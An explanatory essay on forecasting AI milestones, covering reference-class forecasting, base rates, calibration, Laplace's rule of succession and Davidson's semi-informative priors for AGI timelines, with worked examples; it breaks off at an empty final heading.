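# Forecasting AI capabilities from base rates, trends and expert judgement, and when these methods fail

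## What a timeline forecast is and what it rests on

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do things that it cannot yet do. Forecasters call each such achievement a milestone. A milestone may be narrow, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics, or very broad, such as doing every job as well as a person. It needs a definition clear enough that people can agree afterwards on when it was reached. If people mean different things by "every job", they will still disagree about whether the forecast was right after the date has passed.

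Few forecasters have a detailed causal model of how research turns into new abilities. Most instead rely on some mixture of counting how often comparable things happened in the past, extending a measured trend, and asking researchers how hard the problem seems.

### A probability for every date

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. In practice a forecaster usually states it as a handful of cumulative probabilities, like these invented ones:

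| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has been reached |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2029 | 25% |
| 2032 | 50% |
| 2038 | 75% |
| 2050 | 90% |

The median is 2032, which means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 10–90% range runs from 2027 to 2050 and holds 80% of the probability. The last 10% covers everything after 2050, including the possibility that the milestone never comes. A second forecaster could give the same median with a range of 2030 to 2035. That forecaster would be claiming to know much more, but a headline giving only "2032" would hide the difference. For this reason, *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) analyses answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 that asked readers for 90% ranges instead of single numbers.

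The same table also gives a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. LibreTexts' *Failure Rates and Survival Probabilities* defines a component's failure rate in the same way. The table gives a 25% probability that the milestone arrives between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. If it has not arrived by the end of 2029, only 75 percentage points of probability remain, so the chance for those three years rises from one in four to 25/75, or one in three.

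### Cases like this one

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report by two psychologists for the US military's research agency, distinguishes two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Someone predicting the sales of a new novel knows its author, style and plot, and may also know how novels of that type usually sell. In today's terms, the earlier novels of that type are the reference class, the set of past cases with which the forecaster groups the new one. The share of them that sold more than, say, 15,000 copies is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the class.

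A base rate is easily confused with a prior, which is the probability someone holds before taking the evidence at hand into account. For example, a traveller might think there is a one in five chance that the train will be late before looking at the departure board. This prior is also a base rate if the traveller got it by counting last year's late trains, but not if it came from general pessimism. Kahneman and Tversky made this distinction, defining a base rate by the kind of data and a prior by the order in which information arrives. An expert prior, a specialist's starting belief about how hard a problem is, may therefore rest on no counted cases.

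People tend to neglect base rates even when they have them. Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* describes experiments in which both naive and sophisticated subjects chose the outcome that best matched their impression of the case and paid little attention to how common that outcome was. When planning a project, a builder may see that a strike, a late delivery and bad weather are each unlikely, and so promise to finish on time. But if ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is only about 60%. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting optimism the planning fallacy.

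Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. This is the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the case itself (the inside view). *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard example, which comes from Kahneman's own experience. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it needed between 18 and 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

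The outside view does not require a forecaster to throw away what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining the two:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If ρ were zero, the publisher should predict 4,000 for every book of this type, however good it seemed. Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for the case is √(1 − ρ²) times the range for the whole class, so it is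 still 92% as wide when ρ is 0.4.

Kahneman and Tversky conceded that a method that pulls every estimate toward the average will almost never predict something unprecedented, an objection that applies directly to AI. They answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of books, but a weaker one for someone forecasting a single milestone, particularly if missing it would do far more harm than a false alarm.

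### From book sales to tram lines

The 1977 procedure was a proposal, and its inventors said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into routine practice. He reported that large transport projects cost more than forecast, by an average of 20.4% for roads, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 44.7% for rail lines. Seventy years of records showed no improvement, so better models and data had evidently not helped. Flyvbjerg blamed optimism, as well as promoters who deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved.

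In Flyvbjerg's account of reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in it. The class for roads held 172 finished projects, and 80% of them cost at most 32% more than estimated. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate.

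The first practical use, in October 2004, was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the figures for rail instead. They found that the project needed a 40% addition, for a total of £357 million, to have an even chance of staying within budget, and a 57% addition, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance.

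Britain had by then made such corrections compulsory for major projects. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 107 projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the change. Some of that fall occurred simply because larger budgets are harder to exceed, and it does not mean that construction became cheaper. Still, it is an encouraging sign for the forecasting method. The United States, which had not adopted the method, did worse than Britain at finishing projects within budget.

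Roads suit the method because many similar ones have been finished and their costs recorded. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo argue in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that people learn to forecast well when closely similar problems recur often and the outcome is soon known. Weather forecasting meets both conditions. Companies that build chemical process plants have the same incentives when forecasting the cost of ordinary and pioneer plants, but their forecasts are better for ordinary plants because those are more common.

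AI milestones look much more like pioneer plants, because there are no earlier cases of anyone building a machine able to do every job. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no relevant base-rate data, and Flyvbjerg granted that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. AI may still have useful precedents, though. *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), published in *Harvard Business Review*, covered more than 1,300 projects and found that few if any were truly unique, and that managers who thought theirs was underestimated the risks. It recommends breaking a case without an obvious analogue into parts that do have one. A forecaster can do something similar with AI by asking how long famous mathematical problems stay open or how often a technology transforms an economy, though different reference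 classes can lead to very different forecasts.

### The assumption that the shortcuts share

Forecasters may rely on past cases, trends or judgements of difficulty, but in each case they assume stationarity, meaning that the process that produced their evidence will keep working in the same way. For example, someone who allows forty minutes for the drive to work because it has taken forty minutes all year is assuming stationarity, and will be late if a bridge on the route closes.

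Statisticians use the word "stationary" more strictly. Castle and Hendry (2019), in *Modelling our Changing World*, apply it to a series of measurements whose average and spread stay the same over time. Most social and economic data don't meet that standard. British birth rates, for example, dropped sharply after oral contraception arrived, so a forecast based on the average of earlier years would have been too high.

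Extending a trend assumes that the way things are changing will continue, which *What can be forecast?*, a chapter in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, describes as the normal assumption in forecasting. This is looser than strict stationarity, which a rising trend doesn't meet because its level keeps changing. For AI trends, the assumption means that the slope stays steady. For base rates, it means that problems of a given kind keep being solved at the old rate. Expert judgements of difficulty also depend on it, though less visibly. A mathematician's sense that a problem needs another thirty years comes from watching people attack such problems with the methods available so far, and new methods could make that experience a poor guide without making the problem itself any easier.

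Data alone give little warning of such a change. A hospital with years of admission records can forecast demand in its emergency department accurately. The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* describes how COVID-19 changed admission patterns, which made the old records less informative about future demand and the forecasts less accurate, even if the records contained no errors. Experts often leave this kind of risk out of their ranges. Kahneman and Tversky observed that an expert estimating a firm's revenue typically assumes normal conditions without saying so, and that if war or depression comes, "all bets are off". The resulting range covers only the uncertainty that remains if nothing important changes, so it is too narrow.

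### When a forecast has failed

Suppose the milestone in the invented table arrives in mid-2027. The forecaster gave that a 10% chance and may have been right to do so, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single surprise seldom refutes a probability. Castle and Hendry therefore use the term "forecast failure" only for forecasts that go badly wrong relative to their expected accuracy, so the stated range must be judged as part of the forecast.

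The usual standard is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Most people are poorly calibrated. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, subjects gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of some quantity, but the true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of about 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their error rates closely matched their stated probabilities.

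Repeated surprises in one direction are much stronger evidence than a single one. Imagine a forecaster who gives four milestones a 10% chance each of arriving by 2027, and all four arrive. If the events are independent, the probability of this is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. It is far easier to believe that the forecaster's probabilities were too low. One has to count the misses too, however. A calibrated forecaster who had made twenty such forecasts would see four or more come true about 13% of the time, and someone who then quoted only the four would be making an ordinary record look like a disgrace.

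The more serious difficulty is the assumption that the milestones are independent. Suppose a single advance in training methods has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the probability of each milestone from 3% to 73%. Each 10% estimate is still correct, since 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.1. But the chance that all four milestones arrive is now about 0.1 × 0.73⁴, or 2.8%, which is nearly 300 times the 0.01% chance if they were independent.

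The same effect can make luck look like skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. If that person answers every question as though one candidate were certain to win the presidential election, they have an even chance of an excellent score across the whole set, and a better chance of ranking first than an honest forecaster who spreads the probability.

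AI forecasts are exposed to this problem because one improvement in the underlying models can raise many test scores at once. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) describes a contest, organised by Jacob Steinhardt's research group, in which forecasters gave probability distributions for results on four AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Two of the first year's results were far out in the upper tails. Both came from language models, one on a mathematics test and the other on a general-knowledge test, so they are weaker evidence than two independent surprises would be. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the next year's general-knowledge result was again far outside the forecasters' range. This second miss is harder to excuse because the forecasters had seen the first and could have widened their range.

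## Choosing a reference class for AI

A machine able to do every job has no obvious reference class, whereas Flyvbjerg could place a new road among 172 finished roads with little argument. The machine would be a new technology, but it might also be a turning point in economic history, and people have wrongly announced its arrival before. Each description puts it in a different reference class with a different base rate, and the data don't determine which class to use. This is known as the reference class problem.

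### A patient bound for Madeira

The English logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine out of ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is English and has consumption. Should he go? Both statistics can be true whether English people with consumption all recover there or all get worse, because they may be too few to affect either figure much. More records of English people in general, or of people with consumption in general, would not settle the question, and Smith's doctor has no records specifically of English people with consumption.

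The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but every added detail removes cases, until the class contains only John Smith. The rule also doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Forecasters of AI face this difficulty. AI has uses throughout the economy, and it may also become a substitute for the researchers who improve it, a combination not found in any earlier invention.

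The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem also affects theories that don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a physical tendency must still say which features of the situation produce it, and someone who treats it as the strength of evidence for a conclusion must say which evidence. Purely personal theories, which allow any degree of belief that is consistent with the person's other beliefs, do avoid the problem, but Hájek calls them "no-theory theories" because they give no guidance. Under such a theory, the doctor would be equally justified in being 90% or 10% confident that Smith will recover.

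Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has consumption, and these do not contradict each other. This is an honest way to state a forecast, but the doctor still has to decide what to recommend. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of a particular AI milestone is an individual case.

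### Electricity and the speed of adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies, the few inventions that end up in use almost everywhere. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy and society. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

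Their reasoning is causal. A new method, such as the large language model, has to be turned into a useful product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can happen only so fast. Electricity is the usual example. In 1900, electric dynamos were common in the industrial countries but had hardly shown up in the productivity figures. Even in this well-studied case, the length of the delay depends on the starting date chosen. Edison's central power station in New York opened in 1882, twelve years before the Niagara Falls plant that some economists take as the beginning of the electrical age.

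The history of electricity bears on when AI will transform the economy. In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. The comparison therefore gives no date for a milestone such as solving a famous open problem, and it is an easy mistake to cite it against an early date for one.

Their evidence on adoption is reasonable but already dated. They reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first one was released. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter *How to Think About Technology*, was still telling a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were adopting generative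 AI in a thoroughly ordinary way.

The weakest part of the comparison is the assumption that AI, like electricity, cannot help with its own adoption. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, but an AI system that could do an engineer's or a manager's job might do part of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the important limits often lie outside the technology, and they point to air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the evident drawbacks. Their reply is convincing where regulators or large institutions have to agree to a change, but less so for a new company that can organise itself around AI from the start.

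The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a more radical objection. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop and become capable enough to make the comparison irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would remove the outside limits, but concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. Both sides therefore see self-improvement as the main threat to the comparison, but disagree about whether it is near and how much it would change.

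### Two changes in the speed of growth

The economist Robin Hanson groups advanced AI with much larger events, the shifts to farming and to industry. His paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of estimated world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each period multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the pattern holds, a fourth period might begin within about a century, with output doubling in days instead of years. Hanson said the data only weakly suggested this.

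This caution is warranted because the class contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and the estimates of output for most of the period are rough reconstructions. The result also depends on how one measures the time between transitions. Two transitions in two million years imply a 0.01% chance of another in any given century. Hanson in effect counted growth in output instead of years. If each mode lasts until output has grown a few hundredfold, the industrial mode may be nearing its end, which makes the probability of another transition substantial. Counting growth is more plausible, since a larger economy supports more people who might invent something, but two cases are too few to establish that it is the right measure.

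### A catalogue of sudden jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for a class with more members. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. The investigators collected possible examples from their knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each example, they chose a metric, such as the tonnage of the largest ships, and assembled its history. They then compared every new data point with an extrapolation of the earlier ones and expressed the difference in years of progress.

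In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so it has come 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It counted a jump as robust if the investigators judged that it also departed clearly from the earlier trend. That condition matters because a departure is less surprising when the earlier data are noisy or sparse.

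The study covered 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump.

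Several different base rates come out of these counts. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the average rate at about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a trend a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁵ ≈ 2.5%

of making a large, robust jump in 25 years. But such jumps also supplied about 14% of all the progress in the average trend. Someone who asks whether a particular trend will jump soon should start near 2.5%. Someone who asks whether a given level of performance, whenever it comes, will arrive in a jump should start near one in seven.

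Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump also depends on the measure chosen and the curve fitted to past progress. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years early if one expects steady linear or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years early on the accelerating curve that naval ships had been following.

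Some large jumps were more predictable than their size suggests. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919 but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Once they could, they crossed at roughly four times the ships' record speed. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have foreseen the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile flight in 1957. For AI, this suggests tracking abilities that are improving steadily but are not yet good enough to be useful, because a record of past successes would not include them.

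The two AI trends in the study, computer chess ratings and errors in labelling images, contained no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. That is mildly reassuring for people who extrapolate AI trends, although two trends are very few and the one for images had only two years of earlier data. Less reassuringly, growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow rather than treat the jump as a one-off.

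### Predictions that came too early

People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon often use past failed forecasts as their reference class. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) and found that more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

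This record is a good reason to distrust a confident announcement, but it is much weaker evidence about when the milestone will arrive. Until it does, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, so the record would look the same one year before success as a century before. In 1957 Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and a sceptic in 1996 could have counted nearly three decades of failure just before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A forecaster should use the failures to judge how reliable the people making predictions are and discount their dates accordingly, not to estimate how often milestones arrive.

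The table applies each class to the same loose question of whether AI will bring an abrupt change within 25 years. The evidence about AI itself is the same in every row.

| Reference class | Past cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Electricity, the internet and a few others | Probably not; the effects spread over decades |
| Changes of growth mode, counted by the calendar | Two in two million years | About 0.0025% |
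| Changes of growth mode, counted by growth in output (Hanson) | The same two | Quite possibly |
| Large, robust jumps in a technology (AI Impacts) | Ten events in 38 trends | About 2.5% for any one trend |
| Predictions of imminent human-level AI | Dozens, with no success so far | Distrust anyone who says yes |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the forecasts concern different milestones. If a test score leapt while offices changed slowly, AI Impacts would record a jump and Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right. Fixing the milestone first removes disagreements like this, but Hanson would still disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor, since they are all forecasting effects on the economy.

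Averaging the classes does not make the choice disappear either. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 90% likely that AI belongs with technologies that have a 2% chance of abrupt change, and 10% likely that it belongs with rare events that have a 50% chance. The combined probability is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068

or 6.8%. Five of those 6.8 percentage points come from the class that the forecaster considers unlikely to apply. Raising its weight from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the answer, and no count of past cases supplies the weight.

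### The dispute over the outside view

If the outside view depends so much on a judgement about the case, it may not deserve its good reputation here. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expected self-improving AI to advance extremely fast, argued about this in blog posts in 2008.

Hanson started from the finding that people who reason from the details of a project are overconfident. Hanson argued that this problem is worse for unprecedented events, because nobody has tested the theories used to describe them. Concepts that have already explained many past events, such as those economists use to study growth, therefore deserve more trust than concepts invented for the case at hand. The outside view can still predict dramatic change, since Hanson's own reference class implies an economy that doubles in days.

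Yudkowsky did not deny the planning fallacy, but objected that the experiments behind the outside view concern things like students finishing essays, where the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. A machine that improves its own design would come from a different process, so the old frequencies need not apply. Yudkowsky's post *Surprised by Brains* describes two imaginary observers who have seen everything in the history of the universe except intelligence, and who argue about what the first humans might do. They would have found no precedent in billions of years of biological evolution for cities appearing within a few thousand years.

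The example shows that a long record can be useless when the process changes, but not how to recognise such a change beforehand. Yudkowsky picked humans with hindsight, and a fair test would also count the many supposed revolutions that turned out to be ordinary. Hanson could fairly reply that nearly everyone with a favourite theory believes their case is different. But Hanson relies on evidence that detailed reasoning does badly on familiar projects, which doesn't show that counting past cases does well on unfamiliar events. Neither method had much of a record with events of this kind.

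Yudkowsky's alternative was a "weak" inside view, which uses causal reasoning to predict what kind of change to expect without claiming precise numbers. This makes it less useful to anyone who needs a date. Detailed reasoning about AI has had at least one success since. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Daniel Kokotajlo about most of what comes next, call the technical predictions in his 2021 scenario "eerily accurate", though they add that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction. One scenario that people remember because it did well is weak evidence for the method, but it does count against the idea that an inside view of AI must fail.

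In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the phrase and name the method they mean. The term once referred to counting outcomes in a reference class. Kokotajlo complained that by 2021 people also used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys, correcting for the biases of one's own social circle, and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. The evidence for counting outcomes does not support these other practices, least of all dismissing strange ideas.

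The broad label may remind people to look beyond their own theories. More exact names would keep that benefit and make weak arguments easier to see. AI Impacts actually counted cases in a class. The comparison with electricity is mainly a causal analogy, and it depends on the claim that the same obstacles will slow AI. Hanson extended a pattern through two transitions. The list of failed predictions is a correction for bias. These arguments don't deserve equal confidence just because they all draw on the past.

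### What makes a class usable

A forecaster can still compare reference classes, and the most important test is whether a class shares a causal mechanism with the case, meaning that whatever made the outcome common or rare in the class also applies to the case. Electricity passes this test for forecasting AI adoption by hospitals and government departments, where training, regulation and reorganisation take time, but not for forecasting the date of a mathematical proof, which needs none of these. The test also makes Yudkowsky's objection more specific, because a critic must name the mechanism that has changed and say how the change would affect the outcome, not just call AI unprecedented.

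The class also needs enough members. If one of two past cases had the outcome, the frequency is 50%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. With 12 out of 38, as in the AI Impacts study, the interval narrows to about 17.5% to 48.7%. Even that is too narrow, because it assumes independent cases, and four of the study's ten events came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. Ambitious research goals and open mathematical conjectures offer larger classes, but they resemble any particular AI milestone less closely.

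Finally, the forecaster should choose the class before knowing what answer it gives. Any case has so many properties that one can nearly always find a class that yields the desired result, as the forum post *By what metric do you judge a reference class* warns. Online debaters call it "reference class tennis" when each side keeps answering the other's class with a new one. Writing down the milestone, the rule for including cases, the measure and the starting date before doing any arithmetic makes it harder to pick a class for its result. The rule must also state whether time is counted by years or by growth, since that choice changed the result from Hanson's two transitions more than most changes of class would. If several classes still qualify, the forecaster should publish each one's result and weight, so that a reader who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the forecast.

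## Estimating a date from the number of years without success

Forecasters can consider how long researchers have tried to build a generally intelligent machine without succeeding, as well as what happened to other projects. The attempt began around 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Forecasters can convert those years of failure into a probability of success by any future date, using a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different problem.

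### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Using the past success rate as the probability works badly. After three sunrises in three days, it gives a fourth a probability of one, and for a goal that nobody has reached, it gives a probability of zero, however briefly people have tried.

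Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AI, let a trial be one year of research. If the yearly chance of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1), and the same average for n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that next year fails too, given n failures so far:

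chance of another failure = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. By the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without it, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of sixteen more failures, up to the end of 2036, was

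65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Years, months or decades

The choice of a year as the trial length was arbitrary, and a different length can give a different forecast. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the chance that the next ten will be quiet too. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten trials of a year each and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of one in two and the second gave it one in eleven.

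Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit by cutting the record into ever smaller pieces. If T years without success make up N trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N(1 + t/T) + 1) that the next t years will also bring none. As N grows, this approaches

chance of no success in the next t years = 1/(1 + t/T)

For the earthquakes the answer is one half. For AI it is 1/(1 + 16/64) = 0.8, which again means a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The choice of unit matters a great deal near the start of a record, but hardly at all after one this long. The formula also gives the rule of thumb that a wait that has lasted T years has an even chance of ending within another T years.

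If an event has already happened S times in a fixed period of T years, the chance that it won't happen again in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1). If the forecaster chooses a period that starts at the first recorded event, the power is −S, because that period was bound to include the event. In one example, Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was seven years earlier, so the chance of another within seven and a half years is 1 − 1/(1 + 7.5/7), or about 52%.

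### An even chance in the first year

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 1/2 chance of success on the first trial, whatever is already known about the problem. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. They had good reason to think otherwise, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The time-invariant version has the same fault. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast, or when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

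The excess optimism fades slowly. Davidson's later note, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003. After the building had stood for 19 years, the rule gave it a 1/21 chance of collapsing in the next year. That is far too high, because people know much more about office towers than that this one is still standing. Davidson finds the rule more acceptable for questions such as how long Christianity will last, where the main reason to expect it to survive is that it has already lasted 2,000 years.

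### Davidson's formula

Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's imaginary extra trials but let the forecaster choose them. Suppose there are v "virtual successes" among v/f virtual trials. The share of successes is then f, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. Adding n real failures gives

chance of success on the next trial = v/(v/f + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

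Laplace's rule is the special case in which f = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson calls the prior semi-informative because the forecaster picks f using some knowledge of similar goals but no knowledge of how AI works.

When v = 1, the same cancelling as before gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

For f = 1/100, this is 16/(100 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/179, or about 9% by 2036. For f = 1/300, it is 16/379, or about 4%. The table shows the results for other values.

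| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1/1064 | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364, because someone who starts at 1/300 already expects a long wait. If that person had ignored the failures and kept using 1/300, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 5.2% instead of 4.2%. The familiar argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long is therefore weak. An estimate as low as 1% requires a belief, formed before the research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

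The other input, v, determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, gives an example with a starting chance of 1/100 and 100 failures. With one virtual success (v = 1), the chance falls to 1/200, and with ten it falls only to 1/110. A large v suits someone who has seen many similar projects and is confident about how hard this one is. A very small v suits someone who thinks the goal is either very easy or very hard, since early failures then nearly rule out "very easy". Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the 2036 figure from 8.9% to 6.4% when f is 1/100, but only from 4.2% to 3.6% when f is 1/300.

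### Choosing the first-trial probability

Almost no ambitious project succeeds in its first year, so nobody can estimate f by counting first-year successes. Davidson instead infers f from the success rate over a longer period. In an invented example, a quarter of hard problems in computer science are solved within 20 years. Setting the probability of success within 20 years, 20/(1/f + 19), equal to 0.25 gives f = 1/61.

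The report uses four real reference classes. Davidson considers the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists eleven successes in this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so Davidson's cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within a century, which makes f about 1/300. An optimistic estimate of a 50% chance within 50 years makes f about 1/50.

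The second class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes that history contains two such events and that their probability depends on the amount of technological progress rather than the number of years, which puts f below 1/130. Hanson's two changes of growth mode raised the same question of what to count. Davidson uses a third class to avoid predicting too many revolutions at once. He supposes that scientists in 2020 were working toward ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than one to arrive every 20 years, on average, which suggests an f below 1/100. The last class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data, with about one in 170 open conjectures solved per year. Davidson gives it the least weight because proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI.

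Davidson settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 from these four arguments, with 1/300 as the best single guess, but describes all four as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more either way. A factor of three on each side of 1/300 covers nearly the whole preferred range and gives probabilities for 2036 from under 2% to about 9%. The reference classes are strong evidence against Laplace's 50%, but they do little to show where in that range the probability lies.

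### When the clock starts

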